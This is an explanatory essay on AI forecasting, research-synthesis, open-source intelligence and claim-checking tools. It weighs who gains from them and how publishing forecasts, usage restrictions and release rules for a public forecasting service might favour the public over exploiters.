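# Design and deployment choices meant to keep epistemic AI tools defensive

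## Epistemic AI tools and what it means to keep them defensive

Epistemic AI tools are AI systems used mainly to help people form accurate beliefs. Some estimate how likely an event is. Others summarise research, work out from public records what an organisation is doing, or check whether a claim is true. Most run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with added software for searching and managing long tasks.

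The public needs protection from some of the people who can use epistemic AI tools. A forecasting system that helps a city prepare for a shortage can also help a hedge fund buy up supplies first, and a research assistant that helps a reporter trace a company's owners can also help a government trace its critics. Builders and funders have therefore proposed *defensive choices*, which are design or deployment decisions meant to make a tool help the public more than it helps those who would exploit or mislead them. Examples include publishing forecasts instead of selling them and banning campaign use. Whether these choices work depends on who the users are and what alternatives they have.

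### Four kinds of tool

A forecasting tool takes a question about the future and returns a probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a tool from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The tool gave a 7% chance, with its reasons and 212 sources. The answer took five minutes and cost $8. A rival tool gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, estimated 5 to 10%.

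*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes one of these systems. Several AI agents search the news independently, basing each query on the results of the last, and each estimates a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, the system applies a statistical correction, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. When the true probability is about 85%, for example, a model may answer 60%, and the correction raises that figure.

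AI forecasts are now about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting accuracy, giving every question even odds scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. This is one reason why the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports likely parity rather than an AI lead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a direct contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could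 easily explain.

Research-synthesis tools find papers, read them and write up what they together support. OpenScholar, an open-source system that the research institute Ai2 helped to build, answers scientific questions with citations that readers can verify (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). According to Nature Asia (2026), its answers were more helpful than those of human experts around 50% to 70% of the time. In a paper covered by Times Higher Education, Oxford and Imperial College academics estimate that AI could speed up literature reviews nearly twenty times, with people still checking the science (*AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’*, 2026).

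Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is the analysis of publicly available information, such as satellite images, company filings and social media posts. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) recounts how investigators have spent a decade turning such material into evidence of war crimes, environmental harm and human rights abuses. AI takes over some of this work. In Bellingcat's *Using AI In Investigations* (2026), the journalist Craig Silverman describes setting up Claude as a research assistant and searching with facial recognition tools. Silverman's recent investigation exposed a North Korean scam in which fake recruiters tried to get new hires to download malware.

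Claim-checking tools assess other people's statements. In everyday use, a person pastes a suspicious message into a chatbot and asks whether it is a scam. OpenAI says this happens millions of times a month on ChatGPT. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes more ambitious tools. One would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Another would show readers where a claim came from and how robust it is.

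### Why the same tools cut both ways

The hedge fund Bridgewater tested its AIA Forecaster on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The system did slightly worse than the market price, but the two combined did better than the price alone. The second result matters most to a trader because it means the system's forecasts contain information that the price lacks. Such a forecast is a *private signal* if only its owner or paying clients can see and act on it. Start-ups have also noticed that these forecasts can make money. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch, which answered the question about colds, also claims to be beating the stock market.

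OSINT can also be used offensively. OpenAI has described one user who asked ChatGPT to identify who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another who asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. Much the same requests would be ordinary work for a reporter investigating a covert lobbying campaign.

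Claim checking seems to help the public more than it helps deceivers, at least by one count. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, a figure repeated in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. But the ratio counts uses, and one scammer with a well-written message can reach thousands of people who never think to check it. A propagandist can also run a draft through a checker and reword it until no warning appears. Forethought considers a version of this, in which politicians respond to automatic flagging by using subtler language. It still expects a strongly positive effect because the origin of a claim is hard to fake, which is plausible but a guess, since the tool barely exists yet.

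In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat this two-sidedness as normal for AI. The pattern recognition that spots an intruder on a network can also help the intruder avoid notice. They say that which use prevails depends on factors such as who gets access and at what price, how the developer releases the system, and how easily others can modify it. They also think attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding against all of them.

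Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) proposes AI tools for forecasting, scenario planning and open-source intelligence (OSINT) for general use. It calls them "double-edged swords" that could empower unsavoury actors as much as society at large, or more. Forethought's best guess is that building them does good overall, but it wants people to revisit that judgement, and it thinks the benefit is most likely if access is broad. It worries that the tools could help people scheme for their own advantage at everybody else's expense. It also worries about the *inference budget*, the amount of computation a user can pay for when running a model on a question. If ever-larger budgets keep producing better foresight, the actors who can afford the best of it could outmanoeuvre the rest and the rich could become even richer.

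This position is in some tension with Forethought's expectation that the main early users will be governments, companies and other organisations. It expects this because the tools may take a lot of time and computation to use well. The public would benefit indirectly, for instance through news stories that draw on OSINT analysis. The effects would then depend heavily on which organisations have the tools and when they get them.

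Lukas Finnveden had made that argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* in August 2024. Finnveden thinks it is probably good for such capabilities to become widely available quickly. If they grow powerful enough, Finnveden argues, it could be essential for several key players, such as AI companies, governments and opposition parties, to get them at a similar time so that each can check the others. If a government could foresee the effects of its own bill a year before the opposition could, it would spend that year facing criticism from people who knew much less than it did.

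Similar timing is hard to arrange. In the essay, Finnveden expects frontier AI companies and governments to have a big advantage when transformative AI first arrives, because of their access to the strongest models, and he wants AI companies to start forecasting efforts in-house. An opposition party has no comparable access. Equal access to a tool also doesn't ensure equal benefit from it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) tested six AI tools against a published review of a weather pattern and the 102 articles behind it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 15 of the articles without library access and 79 with a university's access, while OpenAI's Codex found 42 and 82. Two users of the same tool would have gotten very different pictures of the field if only one had library access. Capital makes a similar difference with forecasts, since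 anyone with $8 can ask about next month's interest rates, but trading on the answer takes capital.

### Defensive compared with what?

The broader strategy is *differential technology development*. Its advocates doubt that anyone can simply halt a technology, so they try to speed up protective technologies relative to harmful ones. Finnveden's version is to advance AI's ability to understand and predict the world faster than its ability to build new technologies, and its ability to persuade people of true things faster than its ability to persuade them of any claim, true or false. This strategy concerns what to build, while defensive choices mostly concern the terms on which people get the tool once it exists.

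Judging such a choice takes a comparison. Imagine two worlds that are alike except that in one of them the builder makes the choice, and ask who gains from the tool in each, and by how much. Write ΔP for the difference the choice makes to the public's benefit, and ΔE for the difference it makes to the benefit of those who would exploit or mislead the public. The choice is defensive in effect if

ΔP − ΔE > 0.

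Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but their signs and rough sizes are often clear enough to argue about. A restriction usually lowers both, and it passes if exploiters lose more than the public does. Opening a tool up usually raises both. For example, the release of OpenScholar's code adds little for a wealthy lobbying firm, which could probably have paid for something equivalent, but a lot for an opposing patients' group, which probably could not. A restriction can pass this test and still be a mistake if exploiters lose a great deal but the public also ends up worse off, so ΔP needs to be considered on its own too.

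An accurate tool can still fail the comparison. The AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters, but that doesn't determine whether the public ever sees its forecasts. A tool can also fail while being safe in the usual sense of refusing dangerous requests and leaking nothing private. ChatGPT revealed no confidential facts about the Mongolian petition, but a different user described in the same OpenAI report had it find and summarise each day's news of relevance to China, including on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Good intentions are no guarantee either. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a misinformation tracker could gain enormous influence by becoming widely trusted, and could be very hard to dislodge if that trust proved misplaced (trust lock-in).

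### Five questions

Many defensive choices are restrictions, and their reach depends on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can set a *usage policy*, which says what customers may do with the model, and enforce it through refusals, monitoring and account bans. For example, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that had used its models to write comments attacking US technology policy and to help design social media monitoring systems. This kind of control doesn't work for an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run or alter the model without the developer's supervision.

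Five questions bring out most of what matters about a proposed choice:

1. Who depends on this tool?
2. What substitute exists?
3. Can anyone see a breach?
4. What does the rule cost legitimate users?
5. Will it survive commercial pressure?

Threat actors often depend less on an AI tool than its provider might suppose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they typically combine AI with older means such as websites and social media accounts. One user described to ChatGPT operations against Chinese dissidents that involved dozens of tactics, including forging documents and filing abusive reports against the dissidents' social media accounts. Both tactics long predate chatbots, and an operator who lost access to ChatGPT could keep using them.

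A *substitute* is another tool that gives a blocked user nearly the same capability for an acceptable amount of money and effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly catches actors who already appear to use several AI models, including a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters, so restricting one specialised service delays access to similar capability by roughly that long.

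Whether a breach is visible depends on the kind of misuse. The operator who targeted dissidents described the work in the chat, so OpenAI could look for matching activity online. But a customer who asks for a forecast and trades on it elsewhere leaves nothing unusual in the provider's logs.

Restrictions tend to burden legitimate users most where good and bad uses look alike. A rule against identifying people from public traces would hinder Silverman as well as a state hunting for petition organisers. Corsi and colleagues point out more generally that restricting access also limits the spread of defensive applications.

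Commercial pressure works more slowly. Forethought notes that a builder's incentives shape a tool through many small design decisions and through access and pricing. It also notes that organisations with both ample resources and public-spirited incentives are hard to find. For example, a start-up that earns more from trading on its forecasts than from subscriptions has an ongoing reason to delay the public version, whatever it promised at launch.

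### A rough formula for restrictions

Three of these questions combine into an estimate of how much misuse a restriction prevents:

misuse prevented = share of misusers who rely on the tool × chance of being stopped × share with no good substitute

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 out of 100 would-be misusers rely on the tool and the provider stops 30 of them. If only 20% of those 30 lack a good substitute, the provider prevents 6 people from doing what they wanted, or 6% of the original 100 (60% × 50% × 20%). The provider could truthfully report that it stops half of the misuse on its platform, but the effect on the world would be about an eighth of what that figure implies.

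The same invented figures show where effort would pay.

| Factor | Starting value | Result if it rises by 10 points | Result if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the tool | 60% | 7% | 10% |
| Stopped | 50% | 7.2% | 12% |
| No good substitute | 20% | 9% | 30% |

Perfect enforcement would only double the effect, from 6% to 12%. Raising the smallest factor, which here is the share of misusers who have no alternative tool, could increase the effect most. A single provider has less control over this share than over the other factors, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. To raise this share, a provider can get several competitors to adopt the same rule, or attach the rule to something rivals lack, such as a private dataset or a very large inference budget. Where neither is possible, spending more on monitoring is probably not worth the money.

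The formula should count people as "stopped" only if they stay stopped, and OpenAI's 2025 report describes the Russian operation as a repeat offender. The formula also measures the number of people stopped, although what matters is the harm prevented. If the 6 people the rule stops are amateurs, and the 94 who carry on include every state agency and well-funded campaign, the rule has prevented much less than 6% of the damage.

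The burden on legitimate users has to be weighed against the misuse the rule prevents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tool has 10,000 honest users and 100 misusers, and that the rule wrongly blocks 1% of the honest users. The rule then turns away 100 honest people to stop 6 misusers. This could still be worth doing if the 6 would have done serious harm and the 100 lose an afternoon, but someone has to justify it.

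The formula leaves out some real effects, most of which favour restriction. A misuser who takes three months to find a substitute loses that time, which may be most of an election campaign. Switching also costs money, since running an open-weight model takes hardware and skilled staff, and the replacement may do the job less well. Restrictions also deter some people, who read the rules and never try, so they don't appear in any count of banned accounts. Deterrence is likely to be weakest among state-backed operators, who can open another account when they lose one.

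## Publishing forecasts instead of selling them: who gains and why

Restricting a forecasting tool works only if the provider can find misusers and keep them out. Publishing the forecasts doesn't require the provider to do either. A hedge fund or a hostile government can still read them, but so can everyone else, and traders lose the exclusive access that gave the forecasts most of their value to them.

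### What a private forecast earns

Take a contract that pays $100 if a strike closes a certain port next month, and nothing otherwise. It trades at $50, so the market puts the chance at about 50%. Someone with a private forecast of 70% buys one. If 70% is the right figure, the buyer has a 70% chance of gaining $50 and a 30% chance of losing $50:

0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $50 = $20.

The seller can expect to lose the same $20. The trade moves money from one trader to another and doesn't change the chance that the port closes. If the forecast's owner publishes it before buying, other traders bid the price up. At $70, the expected gain from buying is 0.7 × $30 − 0.3 × $70 = $0.

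*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) compares secret and public knowledge of a coming harvest in a model economy. The only good is corn, and everybody will have either 200 units or 80, depending on the harvest. People can trade claims on future corn but can't store it or grow more. Someone who secretly learns that the good harvest is coming can sell their claim on poor-harvest corn, which they know will be worthless, spend the money on good-harvest corn, and end up with 333 units. If everybody learns the same fact at once, prices adjust and everybody ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the news.

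He then adds production to the example. Each person can give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 extra units in one of the two futures, which they must pick in advance. At the original prices everybody picks the poor harvest, because corn is worth more then. After a public announcement that the harvest will be good, everybody switches, and each person gets 202.5 units instead of 200. A person who learns it secretly gets 337.5 units but still invests for the poor harvest, because they can sell claims to that corn at the old price to people who don't know the harvest will be good. The private knowledge makes them richer but doesn't redirect production toward the good harvest.

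The private gain in this example is 55 times the public one (137.5 units against 2.5), so people have a reason to spend far more on secret forecasts than those forecasts are worth to society. Investors are funding such forecasts. AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026) describes a start-up that automates investment research and already supplies live trading signals to an institutional investor.

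Hirshleifer's argument concerns foreknowledge, his term for facts that everyone will learn in time. For example, everyone will know next month whether a port closed, so the only advantage of a forecast about the closure is that it comes early. He also noticed that traders who have bought on a forecast then have a strong incentive to publish it, because the news raises the price at which they can sell.

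### What makes a forecast useful to everyone else

Suppose a hospital gets its supplies through the port. It can stockpile now for $60,000, or wait and pay $100,000 for emergency deliveries if the strike happens. Stockpiling makes sense when the chance of a strike is above 60%. At the market's estimate of 50%, the hospital waits, at an expected cost of $50,000. If the published forecast is 70%, waiting has an expected cost of $70,000, so the hospital stockpiles and saves $10,000 on average. If 500 hospitals are in the same position and suppliers can meet the extra orders, the forecast saves them $5 million in total.

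A hospital with cheap storage might stockpile at any probability above 40%, while one with very little space might wait until 80%. If a forecast raises their estimate from 50% to 70%, neither hospital would change its plans, so neither benefits, however accurate the forecast is. The public value of a forecast comes from people whose threshold for acting lies between their old estimate and their new one.

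Some of this value can reach the public without publication. If a fund's purchases push the contract from $50 to $65, a hospital that watches the market learns most of what the fund knows. But that requires a busy market in the right question, and Alexander notes that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A property developer's private forecast of a local planning vote would probably never show up in any price.

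Publishing a forecast can also do harm. Hirshleifer shows that, in an economy with trade but no production, cautious people would pay to keep news from coming out before they had traded, because it would destroy their chance to insure. If a reliable forecast showed which houses would flood in the next decade, their owners could no longer buy affordable cover. But the forecast could also lead to better decisions, such as not building on the flood plain. The benefits seem clearly to outweigh the lost insurance for short-range warnings, but they may not for long-range forecasts about individual homes or people's health.

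### Who pays for a forecast that everyone can read

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which traders must pay to become informed. Informed traders buy when an asset is underpriced, which pushes its price up, and uninformed traders can learn from the price for free. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, they would do no better than the others, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and paying would become worthwhile again. The market can therefore settle only where prices reveal some of the information but leave enough hidden for informed traders to recover the cost of gathering it.

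In the case they solve in full, the share of the purchasable information that the price reveals is

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where c is the cost of the information, a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variation in returns that the information explains divided by the variation it leaves unexplained. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the information. Halving the cost raises this to about 95%.

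If the model is right, cheap AI forecasts will make market prices more informative even if nobody publishes them. Publishing a free forecast as good as the private ones would leave traders with no reason to pay for their own. That would be good for the hospitals, but it would remove the usual source of funding, so a government, a donor or some other line of business would have to keep covering the cost.

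### Bridgewater published a method

The AIA Forecaster, which Bridgewater described in November 2025, shows how good a privately owned system can be and how much its owner can reveal about it without releasing any usable forecasts. Alur and colleagues measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

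| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | Prediction-market set, 1,610 questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | not tested |
| General public | 0.1451 | not tested |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |
| Market price | not available | 0.1106 |
| AIA Forecaster and market price combined | not tested | 0.106 |

The gap between the system and the superforecasters is small enough that it could be due to chance. The second, harder set consists of 322 markets on politics, economics and AI, each sampled on five dates, and leaves out markets with little trading.

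A single run of the system's forecasting agent scored 0.1182 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and averaging ten runs improved this to 0.1140. Asking a language model to weigh up the ten forecasts was worse than averaging them (0.1168) because the model overweighted outliers. A supervisor agent that looked up the disputed facts did better, at 0.1125, partly because the system used only its high-confidence revisions. The final correction multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by √3, which turns 60% into about 67% and 80% into about 92%.

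Search matters even more on current events. On 64 live markets, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The second score is worse than answering 50% every time. The market price scored 0.1111 on the same questions, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system was better. The live test is still useful because most of the evidence comes from questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of parity claims based on such tests, since a search can turn up the answer by accident. Bridgewater estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results, and removing every suspicious result barely changed the score.

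The best combination gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market price and one-third to the AIA Forecaster, though the system's weight could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 47%. The system added only modest information. If the combined forecast is well calibrated, an improvement of about 0.005 in the Brier score means that it typically differed from the price by about 7 percentage points. That edge is much smaller than the 20 points in the port example, and trading costs would reduce it.

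A competent team could build a similar system from the report, which gives the number of runs, the correction and the underlying model. The team would lack Bridgewater's internal news collection and would have to guess which search companies "Search-A" and "Search-B" are. It would also learn nothing from the report about next month's strike. Publishing a method makes forecasting easier for everyone with the skill to use it, including rival funds, but hospitals benefit only if somebody runs the system on their question and tells them the result. Publishing only the forecast lets a hospital act on it immediately and judge the source by its past accuracy, but the hospital can't rerun the system for a different port.

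Bridgewater remains open about design. *桥水的“AI改革”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Bridgewater staff have publicly explained how they built Pat, an AI research assistant that hundreds of the firm's investors use every day. Pat draws on nearly 50 years of written trading logic, which competitors can't reproduce from a talk. The firm also gives away some research, but its *Research & Insights* says the firm's insights "deliver returns for our clients", and Bridgewater keeps a separate site for those clients.

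### Where AI forecasting stands, and who can read it

AI forecasters caught up with the best humans quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still reported superforecasters ahead of the best model in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, the best bots trailed the site's professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, then nearly tied them this summer. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies involved, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

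Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* to ForecastBench's ageing human scores. That matters for who forecasts best, but who profits depends more on whether AI can beat the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the price that came with each question. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably did better. A forecaster who copied the price would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point scale, while the benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reaches the conclusion in its title from 25 rounds of the same benchmark.

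These results conflict with Bridgewater's less than they seem to. The AIA Forecaster was also less accurate than the market price on the harder question set, and it helped only when its forecasts were combined with the price, which Dominus didn't test. The preprint tested whether frontier models in general add information, whereas Bridgewater had built a system around one. An ordinary model probably adds little to a busy market, and a carefully engineered system adds some. The public has more to gain from either where there is no market price to copy.

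AI is weaker at conditional forecasts, which decision-makers often need. For example, a health ministry may want to know what will happen to infections if it closes schools. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts anyway.

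Most organisations in the field publish some things and sell or keep others. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, does both. Wilson (2026) reported on the spring contest there in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

| Organisation | Open to everyone | Sold or kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Questions, tournaments and results | Private forecasting sites, hired professional forecasters |
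| Forecasting Research Institute | ForecastBench rankings, forecast files and code | |
| FutureSearch | Claimed investment results | Answers to customers' own questions |
| Preseen | At least some answers, on public web pages | The system behind its claimed Kalshi profits |
| KelAI | | Trading signals for institutions |
| Bridgewater | The AIA Forecaster's method, some research | Client research, investment decisions |

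The free forecasts mostly answer questions that interest many people. Someone who needs to know about a particular port has to request a forecast. FutureSearch charges $8 a question, so price is hardly an obstacle. Finding out that the service exists and wording the question well may be harder.

### Hurricane forecasts reach people who act on them

Publishing forecasts has worked most clearly for weather. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind, whose AI model was one of the best that season at predicting the paths of Atlantic storms.

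The centre's forecasts are free, broadcasters repeat them to millions of people, and officials' evacuation plans already depend on them. An extra day of reliable warning can therefore change decisions. A hospital that needs three days to move its patients can wait for a three-day forecast it trusts, instead of moving them too early or too late. Energy traders may also profit from the forecasts, but this doesn't reduce the benefit to families who leave in time.

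Few other subjects have all this in place. Nobody has a standing plan for what a town should do when the chance of a port strike passes 60%, and no official has the job of announcing it. A forecasting service that wants similar results would have to find the people with decisions to make and agree with them in advance on which events to forecast, which takes longer than putting probabilities on a website.

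### Does publication level the field?

Publishing a forecast gives everyone the same information, but some people can do more with it than others. A family without a car gains less from an evacuation warning than a family with two. A large hospital can stockpile within days, while a small clinic may have neither the cash nor the storage, and could end up worse off if larger buyers take the available supplies first. In markets, the $20 gain in the port example still goes to whoever trades before the price moves, most likely a firm with software that reads the announcement in milliseconds.

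A rival can also try to improve on the published forecast. Suppose a fund spends more on computation and correctly puts the chance of the port strike at 78%. If nobody had published a forecast, the fund could have bought contracts at $50 and expected to gain $28 on each. With the public forecast at 70% and the price at $70, it can expect to gain $8. Publication has removed about 70% of the fund's expected gain, but the fund will tend to stay ahead because it gets the public forecast free and can combine it with its own, much as Bridgewater combined its system's forecasts with the market price.

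How much a rival gains from extra computation depends on how it uses it. Running the AIA Forecaster five times instead of once made it much more accurate, but going from five runs to fifteen added only a little. Adding more forecasters can hurt. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly tied. Better search helped the AIA Forecaster more, improving its score from 0.1230 to 0.1140 before the supervisor and the correction were applied. A rich rival would therefore probably do best to buy data and better models, which are harder for a public service to match than a few more runs. These tests mostly repeated the same procedure, so they don't settle Forethought's worry about ever-larger inference budgets. A system that used the money to investigate more deeply might keep improving.

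In Dominus's results, most forecasters who started from a good public forecast made it less accurate, so most rivals should have little to add to a strong published forecast. But the exceptions are likely to be well-funded specialists, the actors a public service would most like to restrain.

Those specialists can also choose their own questions. A public service might cover a few hundred events that matter to many people, but a fund could ask 50,000 questions covering every supplier and regulator that affects its investments. At $8 per question, this would cost $400,000. The fund could then look for the few useful answers that nobody else has thought to seek.

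## Release rules for a public forecasting service

A public forecasting service has to decide what to forecast, when to release each forecast and who may profit from it. AI forecasters have little experience with these decisions, but statistical agencies and financial data companies have a lot, because their crop estimates and consumer surveys also move prices.

### Who chooses the questions

If staff choose the questions, the questions will have clear answers but may not matter to anyone. Users such as hospital managers and town officials know which probabilities would change their plans, but they may word questions too loosely to score. Funders will pay for questions they care about, and may steer the service away from awkward ones. A reasonable arrangement is for users to propose questions and for staff to word them and publish a list of the proposals they rejected, with reasons. If a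 shipping company funds the service and every question about dock safety is on that list, readers will have reason to suspect that the company influenced the selection.

A new question can also reveal information. If a service asks whether a certain bank will fail by March, the question may frighten depositors before they see the forecast. Asking the same question about every large bank, and adding questions only on fixed dates, removes most of that signal.

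### When forecasts come out, and who sees them first

Continuous updating gives the freshest forecasts, but it favours readers whose software checks the page every second. A weekly release lets everyone be ready when the forecast comes out, but that forecast may be six days old when a strike begins. A service can instead publish on a schedule and release urgent changes to everyone through the same channel. If urgent releases become routine, the scheduled ones are too far apart.

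Selling early access brings in money. *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) describes how Thomson Reuters did this with the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, a survey of how American households see the economy. The company bought exclusive distribution rights in 2007 for more than $1 million. About a dozen high-speed trading firms, each paying over $6,000 a month, got the number at 9:54:58. Other subscribers got it at 9:55:00, and the university posted it online at 10:00. The two-second lead therefore brought in roughly $860,000 a year in fees.

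Legal experts thought the early release of consumer sentiment data broke no insider-trading law, since a private company could distribute its data as it liked if it disclosed the practice, according to American Banker's *Early Release of Consumer Sentiment Data to End*. The New York Attorney General investigated anyway, and Thomson Reuters stopped in July 2013. Bloomberg took over in January 2015 with a single release time, under a deal that ruled out early access for at least five years (Poynter, *Bloomberg deal ends early looks at market-moving consumer survey data*, 2014).

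Economists disagree about whether the early tier hurt anyone. Hu and colleagues found that most of the price change happened within a fifth of a second, so everybody who traded after 9:55:00 got a fully adjusted price. Once the early tier ended, prices took several seconds longer to settle. They conclude that tiered release can reduce fast traders' advantage, because those traders mostly compete with each other. But this depends on ordinary investors knowing to stay out of the market for those two seconds, which seems unlikely before the press coverage of June 2013. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Tiered Information Disclosure*, 2019) found that traders who bought and sold aggressively in that window made substantial profits, which is consistent with higher costs for others. In any case, a hospital gains nothing when a price settles four seconds sooner, and an operator who depends on a dozen clients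 for its income has a reason to extend their head start from two seconds to two hours.

Early access like this shows up in trading data. In the first second of the early window, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 stock-index futures contracts, about 33 times the normal rate. There was no such burst on Fridays without a release.

Early access for journalists has a better justification, because it lets them have a clear explanation ready at release. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) used to allow it for crop reports. Staff prepared the reports in a locked room without phones or internet, a procedure dating back to a leak in 1905. Reporters in the room saw each report 90 minutes before its noon release. The department's website took about two seconds to post the report, and news agencies sold clients a faster feed. The USDA (2018) saw evidence of trading worth millions of dollars during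 that head start, and ended early media access on 1 August 2018.

In DTN's *USDA Ends Report Access for Media* (2018), the farm news service's editor, Greg Horstmeier, objected that ending media access would make things worse, because anyone with software to digest dozens of pages of raw data would have a lead of 10 to 30 minutes over the average reader. Indriawan, Martinez and Tse (2021), in *The impact of the change in USDA announcement release procedures*, found no significant change in futures trading around the reports. They measured things like volatility and liquidity, so farmers could still have lost out to faster readers. A forecasting service can avoid most of this problem by releasing a plain summary and a data file at the same instant.

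The locked room is still in use. *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures*, from the Department of Agriculture's statistics service (NASS), explains that even the Secretary of Agriculture learns a report's contents only on entering the room to sign it, just before release. An AI service can get some of the same protection by running its final forecast minutes before publication, so that few people have time to see it first.

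Leaks will still happen, and Regulation FD, the US fair disclosure rule for companies, has a useful provision for them. *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), by the US securities regulator, the SEC, sets out the rule, which took effect on 23 October 2000. If a company gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must also tell the public, simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it wasn't. Critics predicted that companies would stop talking to outsiders, so the SEC limited penalties to knowing or reckless breaches. The rule covers companies that issue securities, so a forecasting service would have to adopt a similar rule voluntarily.

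A forecasting service should treat explanations of a forecast the same way as the forecast. In February 2024 an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics emailed a group of "super users" about a key measure of rental inflation. Traders reportedly acted on the email for more than an hour before the bureau asked them to disregard it, according to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2024). The bureau called the email a mistake and said it kept no list of super users, as Saraiva and Curran (2024) reported. Quartz reported that an official later said the economist seemed to have made a personal list. BLS's *Team of Experts Report* (2024) described the customer-service failures as outside the formal release process. Controls on formal releases don't cover replies to individual clients, so a forecasting service should post any substantive answer about its methods where everyone can read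 it.

### Whether staff and funders may trade

A complete ban on trading is the easiest rule to enforce, but it makes hiring from finance harder and gives up a possible source of income. A looser rule would let people trade once a forecast is public, but someone who already holds a position would still have a reason to distort the forecast. A staff member who bought the port-strike contract at $50 gains $20 if the service publishes 70% and the price rises to match. Inflating the forecast to 85% would raise the gain to $35, and the staff member could sell before anyone knew whether the port would close.

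Market prices sometimes follow a wrong forecast. On the night of the 2018 US elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020, *Projecting Confidence*).

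The SEC's 2000 rules also contain a good test for a ban on trading on unreleased forecasts. Under those rules, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they trade, with exceptions where it clearly played no part in the decision. A service that copies this test doesn't have to prove motive. The ban should also cover funders and contractors. If prices regularly move just before the service revises a forecast, and in the same direction as the revision, someone is probably breaking the ban.

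### Time-stamps and scores

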